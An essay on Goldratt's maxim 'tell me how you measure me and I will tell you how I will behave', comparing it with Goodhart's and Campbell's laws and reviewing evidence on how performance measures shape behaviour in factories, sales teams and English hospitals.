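# Goldratt's maxim: "Tell me how you measure me and I will tell you how I will ..."

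## What did Goldratt mean by the maxim?

Eliyahu Goldratt (1947–2011) was an Israeli physicist who turned to management and developed the theory of constraints, an approach to running factories and other organisations that concentrates on whatever limits their output. His best-known remark, "Tell me how you will measure me, and I will tell you how I ..." comes from *The Haystack Syndrome* (1990), his book about why companies that collect so much data still lack the information they need to make decisions. Goldratt meant that people fit their work to the number their superiors judge them by, and that if the organisation suffers as a result, the number is at fault.

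*Tell Me How You Will Measure Me*, part of K. J. Youngman's online manual A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, places the sentence on page 26 of Goldratt's *The Haystack Syndrome*. Versions differ by a word or two. Barr, in *Tell Me How You Measure Me…*, has "and then I will tell you", and the form in Goldratt's later novel *Critical Chain*, as quoted in Goodreads' *Critical Chain Quotes*, lacks the first "will". Goldratt assigns the blame in a second sentence, which Sean Murphy, a business student at the University of South Florida, gives in his chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, *The Haystack Syndrome* (2003), as "If you measure me in an illogical way…do not complain about illogical behavior." Illogical behaviour here means behaviour that makes no sense for the company as a whole but makes good sense to the person whose appraisal depends on it.

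### The schedule that workers ignored

Goldratt came to the subject through software. In the late 1970s a neighbour who ran a plant making chicken coops asked him for help with scheduling, and he wrote a program that tripled the plant's output within a short time. According to *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007), he presented the program to an industry conference in 1980, it went on sale in the United States as Optimized Production Technology (OPT), and by 1985 a hundred companies had bought it, at a minimum price of $2 million.

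OPT kept some workstations busy and deliberately left others idle part of the time. But most American plants rated workers by individual efficiency, meaning actual output as a share of what the worker or machine could produce, so a worker who followed the schedule and stood idle could expect a poor appraisal. Several of the plants ran into trouble because workers sometimes ignored the schedule and made parts for stock. These unplanned parts disrupted the flow of material through the rest of the plant and endangered the schedule.

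Goldratt raised the problem with managers at industry meetings. By his own account, they agreed with him but mostly kept their efficiency measures. He then changed tactics and wrote *The Goal* (1984) with Jeff Cox, a novel about a manager who saves his factory. Watson and colleagues write that its main purpose was to get workers at plants with OPT to follow the schedules, though it sold far more widely.

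The episode is suggestive but somewhat ambiguous evidence for the maxim. Creative Output, the company that sold OPT, protected the algorithm by installing it in a tamper-proof box, so plants received a schedule without any explanation of how the program had produced it. The confectioner M&M Mars sued after a failed installation, arguing that the seller should have known that OPT did not suit its situation. Workers who disregarded the schedule had their appraisals to protect, but they had also been given instructions that nobody on the shop floor could explain.

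### The goal, the constraint and three sums of money

The theory starts from the global goal, which is the purpose of the whole organisation. Goldratt leaves the choice of goal to the owners, and for a company with publicly traded shares he takes it to be making money now and in the future. A local measure is a number that managers use to judge one person, machine or department, such as the efficiency of a lathe or the budget of a sales office. Local measures would be harmless if local results added up to the result for the whole organisation. A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints gives the example of a chain of fast-food shops in separate towns, where results do add up because no shop waits for another. In a factory they don't, because each department depends on the one before it.

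Goldratt defines a constraint as "Anything that limits the performance of a system relative to its ...". It may be a machine, a shortage of customers or a company's own policy. In *Theory of constraints*, Blackstone (2001) describes a production line with six stations, which can handle 15, 12, 18, 10, 14 and 15 items an hour. The market would buy 12 an hour, but the fourth station can make only 10, so the line sells 10. At that pace the first station runs at 67% efficiency. Its operator could raise the figure to 100% by making 15 an hour, which would also lower the station's cost per part because the same wages would cover more parts. But the line would still sell 10 an hour, while three surplus items an hour would pile up in front of the second station and two more in front of the fourth. "People act as they are measured", Blackstone remarks, and compares the operator to students who study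 only what they expect in the exam.

Goldratt's procedure for managing such a system has five steps:

1. Identify the constraint.
2. Decide how to get the most out of it ("exploit" it, in his vocabulary).
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision.
4. Add capacity at the constraint, if the company still needs more.
5. Start again, because the constraint may have moved.

The third step is the one that collides with efficiency ratings, since it requires most of the plant to work below its capacity.

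To connect local decisions with the global goal, Goldratt uses three quantities, all in money. Throughput is the rate at which the system makes money through sales, after subtracting costs that vary with each unit sold. If a company spends $30 on materials to make a further $100 of sales, throughput rises by $70. Inventory is the money tied up in things the system intends to sell, and Goldratt stretches the word to cover machines and buildings as well as stock. Operating expense is the money spent on turning inventory into throughput. It includes all wages, even those of production workers, because a company buys labour by the hour or the month and pays for it whether or not another unit goes out of the door. Oil for a machine is inventory while it sits in the can and operating expense once it is in the machine. The usual financial results follow:

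Net profit = throughput − operating expense

Return on investment = (throughput − operating expense) ÷ inventory

In Murphy's summary, the maxim first appears in a chapter about stock. Conventional accounts treat unsold goods as an asset and include part of the factory's running costs in their value until they are sold. Suppose a plant spends $6,000 a week on wages and overheads and sells 80 units every week. In a week when it makes 100 units, the accountant assigns $60 to each, charges $4,800 against the 80 sold and carries $1,200 forward in the value of the other 20. The next week, the plant makes only 60 units and sells the 20 from stock as well, so the accountant charges that week's $6,000 plus the $1,200 carried forward, or $7,200. The plant sells the same number of units and spends the same on wages and overheads in both weeks, but its reported profit is $2,400 lower in the week when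 it reduces its stock.

Goldratt thought that low stocks made a company more competitive. A manager might well agree with him and still refuse to cut them, because the cut would look like a failure in the next set of accounts. This is honest compliance, which means doing what a measure rewards, without deception, even when this hurts the global goal. In the maxim's second sentence, Goldratt tells top management to look at its own accounts before it complains. Throughput accounting, the system that grew out of his work, values stock only at the price of its raw materials, so a plant cannot improve its reported profit by making things nobody has ordered.

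### The P-and-Q example

The fullest demonstration in the book is a puzzle about an imaginary plant. The puzzle is slightly older than the book, and Watson and colleagues trace it to a 1987 presentation by Fox, Goldratt's co-author on an earlier work. The plant has no defects or breakdowns, and its sales forecast is exactly right. It makes two products, P and Q, on four resources, A to D, each available for 2,400 minutes a week. No resource can do another's job. Operating expense is $6,000 a week whatever the plant makes.

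| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price | $90 | $100 |
| Materials | $45 | $40 |
| Margin (throughput) per unit | $45 | $60 |
| Weekly demand | 100 | 50 |
| Minutes at A | 15 | 10 |
| Minutes at B | 15 | 30 |
| Minutes at C | 15 | 5 |
| Minutes at D | 15 | 5 |
| Margin per minute at B | $3 | $2 |

The plant cannot earn the $1,500 a week that most people first calculate by multiplying margins by demand. That figure is the $4,500 margin on a hundred P plus the $3,000 margin on fifty Q, less operating expense. Filling all those orders would take 3,000 minutes at B, or 125% of B's time, according to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *The P&Q Problem*. The other three resources have time to spare, so B is the constraint, and someone has to choose which orders to turn away.

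The usual measures favour Q. *P&Q Answer*, in A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, notes that Q has a higher price, a higher margin, cheaper materials and less labour, at 50 minutes a unit against 60 for P. So the plant makes all 50 Q, which takes 1,500 minutes at B, and uses the remaining 900 minutes to make 60 P.

50 × $60 + 60 × $45 − $6,000 = −$300

With P first, 100 P take 1,500 minutes at B and the remaining 900 go to 30 Q.

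100 × $45 + 30 × $60 − $6,000 = +$300

The last row of the table shows why. One Q earns $15 more than one P but occupies B for twice as long, so with each Q the plant gains $60 and gives up the $90 it would have earned from two P.

Ranking products by unit margin does no harm when B has enough time to meet all demand. That takes 3,000 minutes, and the plant would then earn $1,500 whichever product it made first. Between 1,500 and 3,000 minutes, putting Q first costs one dollar for every minute B falls short of 3,000, hence the $600 difference at 2,400. A company could therefore rank its products by unit margin for years without harm, then begin to lose money with the same measure when orders picked up.

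The maxim applies here to the sales force. According to Murphy's summary, production staff may not care which product they make, but salespeople usually work on commission, and they earn less on a P. A commission of 5% of the price pays $5.00 on a Q and $4.50 on a P; 5% of the margin pays $3.00 and $2.25. The blog Isegoria, retelling the puzzle, lists revenue, revenue less full product cost, and contribution margin as measures a large organisation might use to reward its sales team. All three favour Q, so a salesperson who pushes Q is doing what the company pays for.

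More specifically, the fault is in rewarding each sale separately when all the sales draw on the same scarce minutes at B. One salesperson's Q uses time that a colleague needed for two P, and neither of them can see this on a commission slip. Paying the whole sales force a share of the week's total shipments would still be paying on revenue, but the better plan would then pay them more, since putting P first ships goods worth $12,000 a week and putting Q first ships $10,400.

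It is debatable how much of this applies to real factories. A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints concedes that linear programming, a standard mathematical method for finding the best mix under fixed limits, would give the same answer to the puzzle. In *From the Flawed "Theory of Constraints" to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*, Trietsch (2004) argues that the useful parts of the theory all rest on earlier operations research. He says the rule that the bottleneck governs the whole plant is correct only when capacities never vary and jobs never compete for the same machine at the same moment, "i.e., never". A breakdown at A can make A the bottleneck for an afternoon, and then the $3 and the $2 in the table no longer show which product to make. Trietsch also warns that a firm that pursues throughput and ignores its other costs can waste money on excessive buffers, but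 he grants that the theory often leads to major successes in practice.

These are good objections to permanently replacing the old measures with margin per bottleneck minute. They do much less to justify keeping the old measures, since a commission that always favours Q is no better suited to a bottleneck that moves.

### Idle on purpose

Under the profitable plan, resource A must stand idle for 600 of its 2,400 minutes a week, because 100 P and 30 Q need only 1,800. Its operator could use that time to machine parts for another 40 P, but each P also needs a part from B, which has no minutes left, so the extra parts would wait on the floor. As in the OPT episode, the operator would look worse for following the plan, because an efficiency report would show A at 75% instead of 100%.

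A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints works through a second case from Goldratt. A foreman asks for $3,000 to buy a fixture that would lengthen the work on one common part from 20 minutes to 21. The fixture removes one minute of work at B and adds two at C, which has time to spare. The plant makes 130 of these parts a week, so B gains 130 minutes, enough for four more Q. Weekly profit rises from $300 to $540, and the added profit covers the fixture's cost in twelve and a half weeks. But C's own record shows a five-minute job becoming a seven-minute job. In Murphy's retelling, Goldratt comments that a company which thinks in terms of cost would fire the manager who suggested the fixture.

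The obvious remedy is to rate A and C by something other than efficiency, but Goldratt adds that they must understand the new measure, a condition missing from the original maxim. Subordination conflicts with the common work ethic that a worker with nothing to do should find something to do, and managers who impose it without explanation cannot count on the result. Murphy reports a revised saying for this situation: if you change my measurements to new ones that I do not fully understand, then "nobody knows how I will behave, not even me."

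The revision makes the original claim much narrower. A measure lets a manager predict behaviour only if the person under it can work out which actions will move the number. Operators who have worked under efficiency ratings for years know exactly how to score well on them. They would have to learn this again for dollar-days, the local measures Goldratt proposes later in the book. These multiply a sum of money by the number of days an order is late or stock is held. The sealed OPT box seems to fit the revised maxim at least as well as the original, because it gave workers a schedule they had no way to understand, and some of them fell back on the measure they knew.

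## How does the maxim differ from Goodhart's and Campbell's laws?

Goldratt's maxim is easily confused with two similar laws from the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to guide policy. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued that official figures become corrupt when important decisions depend on them. Goldratt, by contrast, was predicting what a person will do, and he can be right even when every number in the company's books stays accurate.

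### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Economists measure the money supply in several ways, and each bank tended to pick whichever measure had so far moved most closely with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the British experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". In a later account, reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), he grants that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have upset some of the relationships anyway. But the worst breakdowns came in the measures that governments had chosen as targets. So at a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

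Goodhart meant his law half as a joke and based it on a few observations. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Her wording leaves out the statistics, so people can apply it to an exam or a sales quota as easily as to the money supply.

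Goodhart's explanation is partly about behaviour. People change what they do to meet the target, and the old relationship depended on what they did before. He adds that the authorities change too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it, and they may ignore manipulation they see. Goldratt blames whoever chose the measure, but he doesn't consider that the chooser may also come to depend on a good score.

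A measure can also stop tracking its goal without anyone changing their behaviour. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of basketball, where height correlates with skill, but among the tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model such cases by writing the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it. They then keep only the candidates with the highest M and ask whether M still tracks G among them. If G and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the correlation weakens as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If huge errors are common enough, and more common than huge values of G, the correlation turns negative and stricter selection gives worse results. They estimate that even when M and G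 have an overall correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to be more selective than the top 49%. Goldratt's maxim doesn't apply to this problem, because the candidates don't respond to the measure.

### Campbell's law

In the mid-1970s, Campbell wrote about how to evaluate American social programmes and proposed what he called "pessimistic laws". The more a society relies on a number for its decisions, he wrote, the more people will try to corrupt the number, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" that officials wanted it to track. Manheim credits him with reaching the idea before Goodhart.

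Campbell's comparison of votes and census figures in Chicago shows how much a measure's trustworthiness depends on its use. People distrusted the vote count despite its elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had very few. His explanation was that jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently.

Campbell's police example shows damage to both a measure and the work it measures. Superiors rated some police departments by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could falsely raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also bargain with a burglar caught in the act, who might get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some he probably hadn't committed. These bargains also led courts to hand out the wrong sentences.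 Campbell took this evidence seriously but called it mostly anecdotal.

### Damage without gaming

Gaming means raising a measured number in a way the measure's designer did not intend. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska compare it to tax avoidance and distinguish it from fabrication, though other writers also use the word for false reporting. Their classic example is a 1950s Soviet cartoon about a nail factory that meets its target, set in tons, by making a single enormous nail. The nail is real and breaks no rule, but it isn't what the planners wanted.

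The salesperson in the P-and-Q puzzle complies honestly. The company pays a higher commission on Q because it wants to sell more Q, and the salesperson sells Q to real customers at full price. The orders, margins and commissions are all correct, but the plant loses $300 a week. The half of Campbell's law about distorted work fits this case, but neither Goodhart's law nor the half of Campbell's law about corrupt numbers describes it well. With B at full capacity, managers would have made the same mistake if they had used unit margin only to plan production and never to set pay.

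The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Campbell wanted to learn from cases in which someone had exposed the corruption. In a Texarkana experiment, for example, an outside evaluator found that a firm paid by test-score gains was teaching pupils the answers. An outside evaluator would find nothing wrong at the P-and-Q plant. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) makes a similar point about government, where measurement can do harm "even when people operate with the best of intentions".

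Management writers had described honest compliance long before Goldratt. Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* summarises cases that V. F. Ridgway collected in a 1956 paper. A law enforcement agency gave its investigators a quota of eight cases a month, so towards the end of the month they picked quick, easy ones and left more urgent cases waiting. Production managers trying to set a monthly record neglected repairs. None of them had to falsify anything. Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known title in 1975, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was the university that hopes for good teaching but rewards research.

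The basic observation was not new in 1990. Goldratt added that a sensible-looking measure goes wrong in a factory because the value of local work depends on a constraint somewhere else. Ridgway's investigators presumably knew they were leaving the urgent cases for later, whereas a salesperson who pushes Q has no such sign that anything is wrong.

### The maxim as algebra

Economists have a small model that expresses Goldratt's prediction in one line. It grew out of a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on workers with several tasks, and George Baker gave it a geometric form in 2002. In the model, an employer hires a worker (the "agent") whose job has two parts. The worker puts effort e₁ into one part and e₂ into the other, written together as e = (e₁, e₂).

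True value to the employer = f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂

Measured performance = g·e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂

Cost of the effort to the worker = ½|e|² = ½(e₁² + e₂²)

The employer cannot base the contract on true value, so she pays a fixed wage plus a rate b for each unit of measured performance. The worker chooses effort e to maximize b(g·e) − ½|e|². A little more effort on the first task earns bg₁ and costs e₁ per unit of effort, so the worker adds effort until e₁ = bg₁. Likewise, e₂ = bg₂ for the second task.

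e = b·g

The true value f does not appear in this answer, so anyone who knows the measure and the rate can work out what the worker will do without knowing what the job is for. The worker must also know g, which agrees with Goldratt's later admission that he could not predict behaviour under a measure people didn't understand.

Surplus is the true value minus the cost of the effort, or b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². It is largest when b = (f·g)/|g|², and it then equals

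½|f|²cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows. The length of g makes no difference, since the employer can halve the rate if the measure doubles. Only its direction counts. Suppose both tasks are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1), and the employer sets b = 1.

| Measure g | Effort e | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
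| (1, −2) | (1, −2) | −1 | 2.5 | −3.5 |

A measure that ignores the second task loses half the possible surplus, and no change in the rate can recover it, because θ is 45 degrees. The last measure rises when the worker does damage to the second task. Ridgway's record-chasing managers were in roughly this position, since a machine that is down for repairs makes nothing this month. True value falls below zero, and the employer would do better to pay a flat wage. (The formula still gives a surplus of 0.1 for this measure, but to get it she would have to set b at −0.2 and fine the worker for scoring well.)

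The employer sees g·e exactly in all three cases, and no one reports falsely. The model therefore describes honest compliance, which is closer to Goldratt's maxim than to Campbell's law.

The model, however, leaves out the part of the problem that interested Goldratt most. It holds f fixed, so each task always has the same value, whereas in the P-and-Q plant the values depend on how busy B is. While B has time to spare, an extra P is worth $45 and an extra Q $60. Once B is full, an extra Q displaces two P and an extra P displaces half a Q, so the net values become $15 for P and −$30 for Q. A commission on unit margin still pays in the ratio 45 to 60, so θ goes from zero to about 117 degrees, and a perfect measure becomes harmful even though nobody has changed it. The model also has only one worker, so it can't represent competition between salespeople for B's time.

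### Paying for quantity in Chinese factories

The simple version has another weakness. With g = (1, 0), it predicts that the worker puts nothing at all into the second task, and nothing into either task on a flat wage. Real workers on flat wages do a fair amount of both. Holmström and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people do some work unpaid and that effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, adapt their model to quantity (e₁) and quality (e₂). If the employer pays only for quantity, a rise in the rate changes the two efforts together:

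de₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂) de₁

C₁₂ is how much each extra unit of work on quantity raises the cost of further work on quality, and C₂₂ is how much each extra unit of work on quality raises that same cost. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, each extra unit of effort on quantity reduces effort on quality by half a unit.

Hong and colleagues tested this in five firms in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. During some periods, the workers could earn an output bonus worth about 40% of their base pay. The firms inspected quality only lightly and did not identify who had made a faulty unit. The researchers hired their own inspectors, who secretly checked every unit and recorded its maker, so they could detect drops in quality that management could not.

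Output rose by 16.2% under the bonus compared with the control periods, and the defect rate rose by 72.4%, but the effect differed greatly between two groups. Workers normally paid a flat hourly wage produced 29.0% more, and their defect rate rose by 97.0%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant increase in defects. The researchers attribute the difference to piece-rate workers already working close to their limit. Anyone using the maxim to predict the effect of a new measure would therefore need to know how people were paid before it.

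It also matters whether the boss can see the neglected task. Hossain and List had earlier run an experiment in one of the same factories, where managers could observe the quality of the work, and found no loss of quality when workers were paid a bonus for quantity. Hong and colleagues mention several other field experiments with the same result. They also describe a study in which a journal paid its referees for meeting a deadline. Reports came in much faster, and the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. In cases like these, "how you measure me" seems to include everything the boss can notice, whether or not anyone puts a number on it.

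The Fujian results are good evidence that paying for one thing can pull effort away from another, but weaker evidence of harm to the global goal. A 72.4% increase in defects could cost little or a lot, depending on how many units were faulty to begin with and what a faulty unit costs, and the researchers did not try to find out whether the bonus was profitable.

### Measuring without paying

Goldratt's maxim mentions measurement but not pay. In the model, a measure has no effect without pay, since b = 0 gives e = 0 for any g. Ridgway thought a measure could affect behavior on its own. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, his most quoted point is that people read even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what is important in their job.

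The Fujian experiment weakly supports his view. An encouraging letter to the workers, with no money attached, raised output by 9% over the baseline, and the effect lasted for the whole experiment. That is more than half the 16.2% that the bonus added over the control periods. But the letter was not a measure, and the workers may simply have responded to the attention.

The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied one way a measure could have this effect, which they named strategy surrogation. Manheim, who cites their 2012 paper, explains it as managers forgetting that a measure is an imperfect proxy for the goal and treating it as the goal itself. In the researchers' experiments, people whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy made this mistake more than people whose pay depended on several. Managers who had helped choose the strategy also made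 it less. Pay evidently affects the mistake, but people on a fixed salary can make it too, because it is a mistake about what the company wants.

Real cases usually involve both gaming a metric and letting it replace the strategy. The American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a measure of long-term customer relationships. It put employees under intense pressure to cross-sell, and they opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, treat this as a metric replacing a strategy. That may be true of the executives who kept demanding more cross-selling. But the employees can hardly have thought that secret accounts would strengthen customer relationships, so their conduct looks more like gaming.

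The experiments seem to support using several measures, but Ridgway had already noticed a problem with this. Someone with several targets has to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another, and a list of targets doesn't show how. A single weighted score settles the question in advance, but when the US Air Force tried one, Ridgway found antagonism between crews and lower morale. In the P-and-Q plant, the weights would also have to change whenever B reached capacity.

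## What happens when an organisation changes its measures?

Goldratt wanted companies to keep measuring their departments, but with local measures that showed how much each department had helped or harmed the whole company. He designed two for that purpose, known together as dollar-days. There is little evidence on dollar-days, but more on organisations that changed their measures in other ways, such as factories that gave up efficiency ratings, English hospitals facing waiting-time targets, and a software firm that told its developers to double their output. Behaviour changed in most of these cases, but money, managers or tools often changed as well, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from the measure.

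### Dollar-days

Goldratt measures departments against the schedule. In Murphy's summary, a department can depart from it by failing to do something it was supposed to do, which delays sales, or by doing something it was not supposed to do, which adds to stock. Each kind of departure is measured separately, and the ideal score on both is zero.

Throughput-dollar-days = value of a late order × days late

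Inventory-dollar-days = value of stock × days held

*Flow metrics*, a page on the wiki of the software company Delft Solutions, gives the example of a $50,000 order delivered five days late, which scores 250,000 dollar-days. An example for stock is the 40 surplus parts that the operator of resource A in the P-and-Q plant could make to avoid standing idle. If each contained $20 of raw material, the efficiency report would improve, but $800 of material would sit on the floor. After five days the operator would have to explain 4,000 inventory-dollar-days, compared with zero for standing idle.

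Definitions of Goldratt's measure of lateness vary a little. *Throughput Accounting* (Dugdale and Jones, 1998), a study of how companies applied Goldratt's ideas to their accounts, defines it as the order's throughput multiplied by the days overdue. Murphy uses the value of the lost sales and counts the days from when somebody should have begun to correct the delay.

A department can choose between late orders by multiplying money by time. Suppose one order is worth $10,000 and needs four more days of work, while another is worth $4,000 and needs one more day.

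Large order first: 10,000 × 4 + 4,000 × 5 = 60,000

Small order first: 4,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 5 = 54,000

The small order should go first because it clears $4,000 per day of work, against $2,500 for the large one. This is the same kind of reasoning as the margin per minute at B. The department can use the number to reach this decision without having the theory explained.

A $1,000 order that is already fifty days late adds only another 1,000 to the measure tomorrow, the same as if it had been due yesterday. A busy department could therefore leave a small customer waiting for months and still be doing what the measure rewards.

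A more serious limit is that dollar-days measure a department against the schedule, even when the schedule is wrong. If the managers of the P-and-Q plant schedule all 50 Q first and every department delivers on time, every department scores zero and the plant still loses $300 a week. Goldratt does say that the company must first build the schedule around the constraint.

### The hot potato

Goldratt charges the dollar-days on a late order to whichever department is holding it, even if another department caused the delay. He admits this looks unfair, but argues that only the department holding the order can move it, and that the department will want to get rid of the order like a "hot potato".

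Suppose the machine shop passes a $50,000 order to the paint shop five days late. The paint shop starts with 250,000 dollar-days and gains another 50,000 for each day it keeps the order. This gives it a strong reason to hurry and an equally strong reason to do a bad job. So Goldratt gives the quality inspectors dollar-days too. If they find a fault, they send the order back along with its dollar-days. A paint shop that rushed the work out in one day might get the order back two days later, when it is eight days late and has 400,000 dollar-days.

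This should deter careless work as long as inspectors find the faults and know who made them. The firms in the Fujian experiment did not trace faulty units to the people who made them, so they would not have known whom to send the number back to.

Gupta and Andersen (2018), in *Throughput/inventory dollar-days*, tested the two measures in a simulated supply chain based on a well-known case from the theory of constraints. They were interested in the semiconductor industry, where separate companies increasingly do work that one company used to do. Dollar-days let these companies check on each other without showing accounts they want to keep private. In the simulation, the measures led the companies to work as one system, and the whole network performed significantly better.

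That is useful evidence about the design of the measures, but weak evidence for the maxim, because simulated companies follow the rules that the modellers give them. The most important thing to test is whether real managers would respond to dollar-days in the same way.

The best field evidence is discouraging. Dugdale and Jones describe a 1995 study by the accounting researchers Noreen, Smith and Mackey of 20 companies in the United States and continental Europe that had adopted Goldratt's theory. Measures that multiplied dollars by days lacked credibility at these companies, and some of the other new measures did not seem to influence managers' decisions. In most cases, removing the old reports on labour efficiency and machine use appeared to matter more than anything that replaced them.

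Removing the efficiency reports apparently helped even without a replacement, which supports Goldratt's belief that the reports were making people produce unwanted stock. The result does not support his belief that a better measure produces better behaviour, and a measure may not do so if managers don't find it credible. His warning about measures people do not fully understand seems to apply to dollar-days, whose unit corresponds to nothing in ordinary accounts.

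### New ratios in Britain

The British consultants David Galloway and David Waldron tried to write better local measures from scratch. Waldron, like Goldratt, thought that measures determine behaviour, and he complained that conventional accounts only encouraged people to keep busy. The pair's early departmental measures still relied on standard minutes of work, although they had set out to get rid of such measures, and they later withdrew them. The replacement was a ratio:

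Departmental ratio = departmental throughput ÷ departmental cost

Departmental throughput here meant delivering what the schedule required on the day it was due, neither early nor late. Waldron expected supervisors to raise the top of the ratio by keeping to the schedule and to lower the bottom by using fewer people and less material and power.

Dugdale and Jones point out a flaw in the ratio designed by Waldron, who understood the maxim as well as anyone. Once a department has met its schedule, it cannot raise the numerator any further, so it can improve its score only by cutting costs. The ratio then shifts attention from throughput, which Goldratt thought mattered most, back to the cost-cutting that he blamed conventional accounting for encouraging.

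Old measures are also hard to remove completely. Dugdale and Jones expected companies to go on using conventional costing in their published accounts, whatever they did internally. They warned that two conflicting sets of figures can cause misunderstanding and give managers more room for gaming.

### Evidence from companies that adopted the theory

Noramco, a manufacturing division of General Pump, had a clearer success. *Serve your supply chain, not operations* (Kumar, Chandra and Stoerzinger, 2001) describes a project to reorganise one of the division's main product lines, from the supply of materials to the final customer. Conventional measures of efficiency and utilisation fell, but throughput, inventory and operating expense all improved, and the line's profitability rose by 200%.

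The Noramco case shows that the conflict in Goldratt's puzzles also occurs in a real factory. A manager judged on the old figures would have looked worse for tripling the line's profitability. But the case cannot show that the new measures caused the improvement. A team drawn from several departments had changed the whole system, and suppliers and customers had begun to share information, which helped the division manage its capacity. Those changes might have raised profits under any measures, provided managers were willing to accept the bad efficiency figures.

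*The performance of the theory of constraints methodology* (Mabin and Balderstone, 2003) is the largest collection of results. It gathers published figures from more than 80 applications of the theory and reports mean reductions of 70% in the time between order and delivery and 49% in inventory, with 32 observations for each. Despite extensive searches, Mabin and Balderstone found no reports of failure.

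The averages are less convincing because they include no failures. M&M Mars went to court over a failed project, and several other plants had trouble with OPT. Companies rarely publish accounts of failed projects, and the consultants who helped them have even less reason to. The averages therefore describe what successful adopters achieved, and a company considering the theory should expect less on average. They also cover the whole method, including its scheduling rules and stock buffers, so they don't show the effect of the measures alone.

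Dugdale and Jones had the same difficulty in Britain. They found six companies seriously committed to the new accounting, and in five of them the finance chiefs had believed that the plant would close unless it improved quickly. Managers in that position will probably try many things at once. All six companies credited the theory with saving them, but Dugdale and Jones point out that such accounts usually come from companies that survived.

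Comparisons of the theory with rival methods give conflicting results. Watson and colleagues list studies that compare it with just-in-time production, in which each station makes parts only when the next one needs them. One found that the theory gave less output with more inventory, and two found that it gave more output with less inventory. Another found that the theory did better only until there was enough stock to cover variations in the work, after which just-in-time produced more. Watson and colleagues attribute the conflict to researchers' differing ideas of how to apply the theory. Few factories could have settled the matter in practice, since fewer than 5% of American plants used the theory as their main method of improvement, according to a 2003 survey.

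Critics also say that the theory neglects the long term. Charles Nowlin summarises one critic's objection that it treats capacity, product mix, demand and prices as fixed, though a company can change all of these over time. Waldron accepted a similar criticism of his own version, saying that "unashamedly TA [throughput accounting] has a short-term focus". He first needed such figures when he was running companies in severe financial difficulty and meeting their bankers every week.

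This criticism is slightly unfair to the whole theory, since Goldratt's fourth step is to add capacity and his fifth is to look for the next constraint, but it is a good criticism of dollar-days. They count orders already placed and stock already held. A department could stop training apprentices, or put off an overhaul until next year, and keep both numbers at zero. Goldratt's definition of the goal includes making money in the future, but neither of his main local measures would show the loss until orders began to run late.

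### Waiting times in English hospitals

Public services provide a stronger test, because a government can impose a measure on every hospital at once, including those that would not have volunteered. In the early 2000s the British government limited how long patients in England could wait for a planned operation, and lowered the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Under this policy, which became known as "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's results, and managers who did badly could lose their jobs.

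*Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the policy. It examined the proportion of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six, nine or twelve months.

Estimated effect = change in England − change in Scotland

Comparing the two countries cancels out anything that altered waits equally in both, such as a quicker surgical technique. The estimates differed between published and unpublished data, but the proportion of long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both.

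England might also have spent more money on the problem. In a second paper, *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), Propper and colleagues dealt with this by comparing English hospitals that were under different amounts of pressure from the target. They again found that the target shortened waits, and they saw no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched work to achieve this or that patients left in worse health.

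Scotland also counted its waiting patients, but the English government added publicity and the threat of dismissal. The result is therefore evidence about the effect of attaching consequences to a number, and little evidence about the effect of measurement alone.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence of what else hospitals did under the targets. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, and some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost vision over two years.

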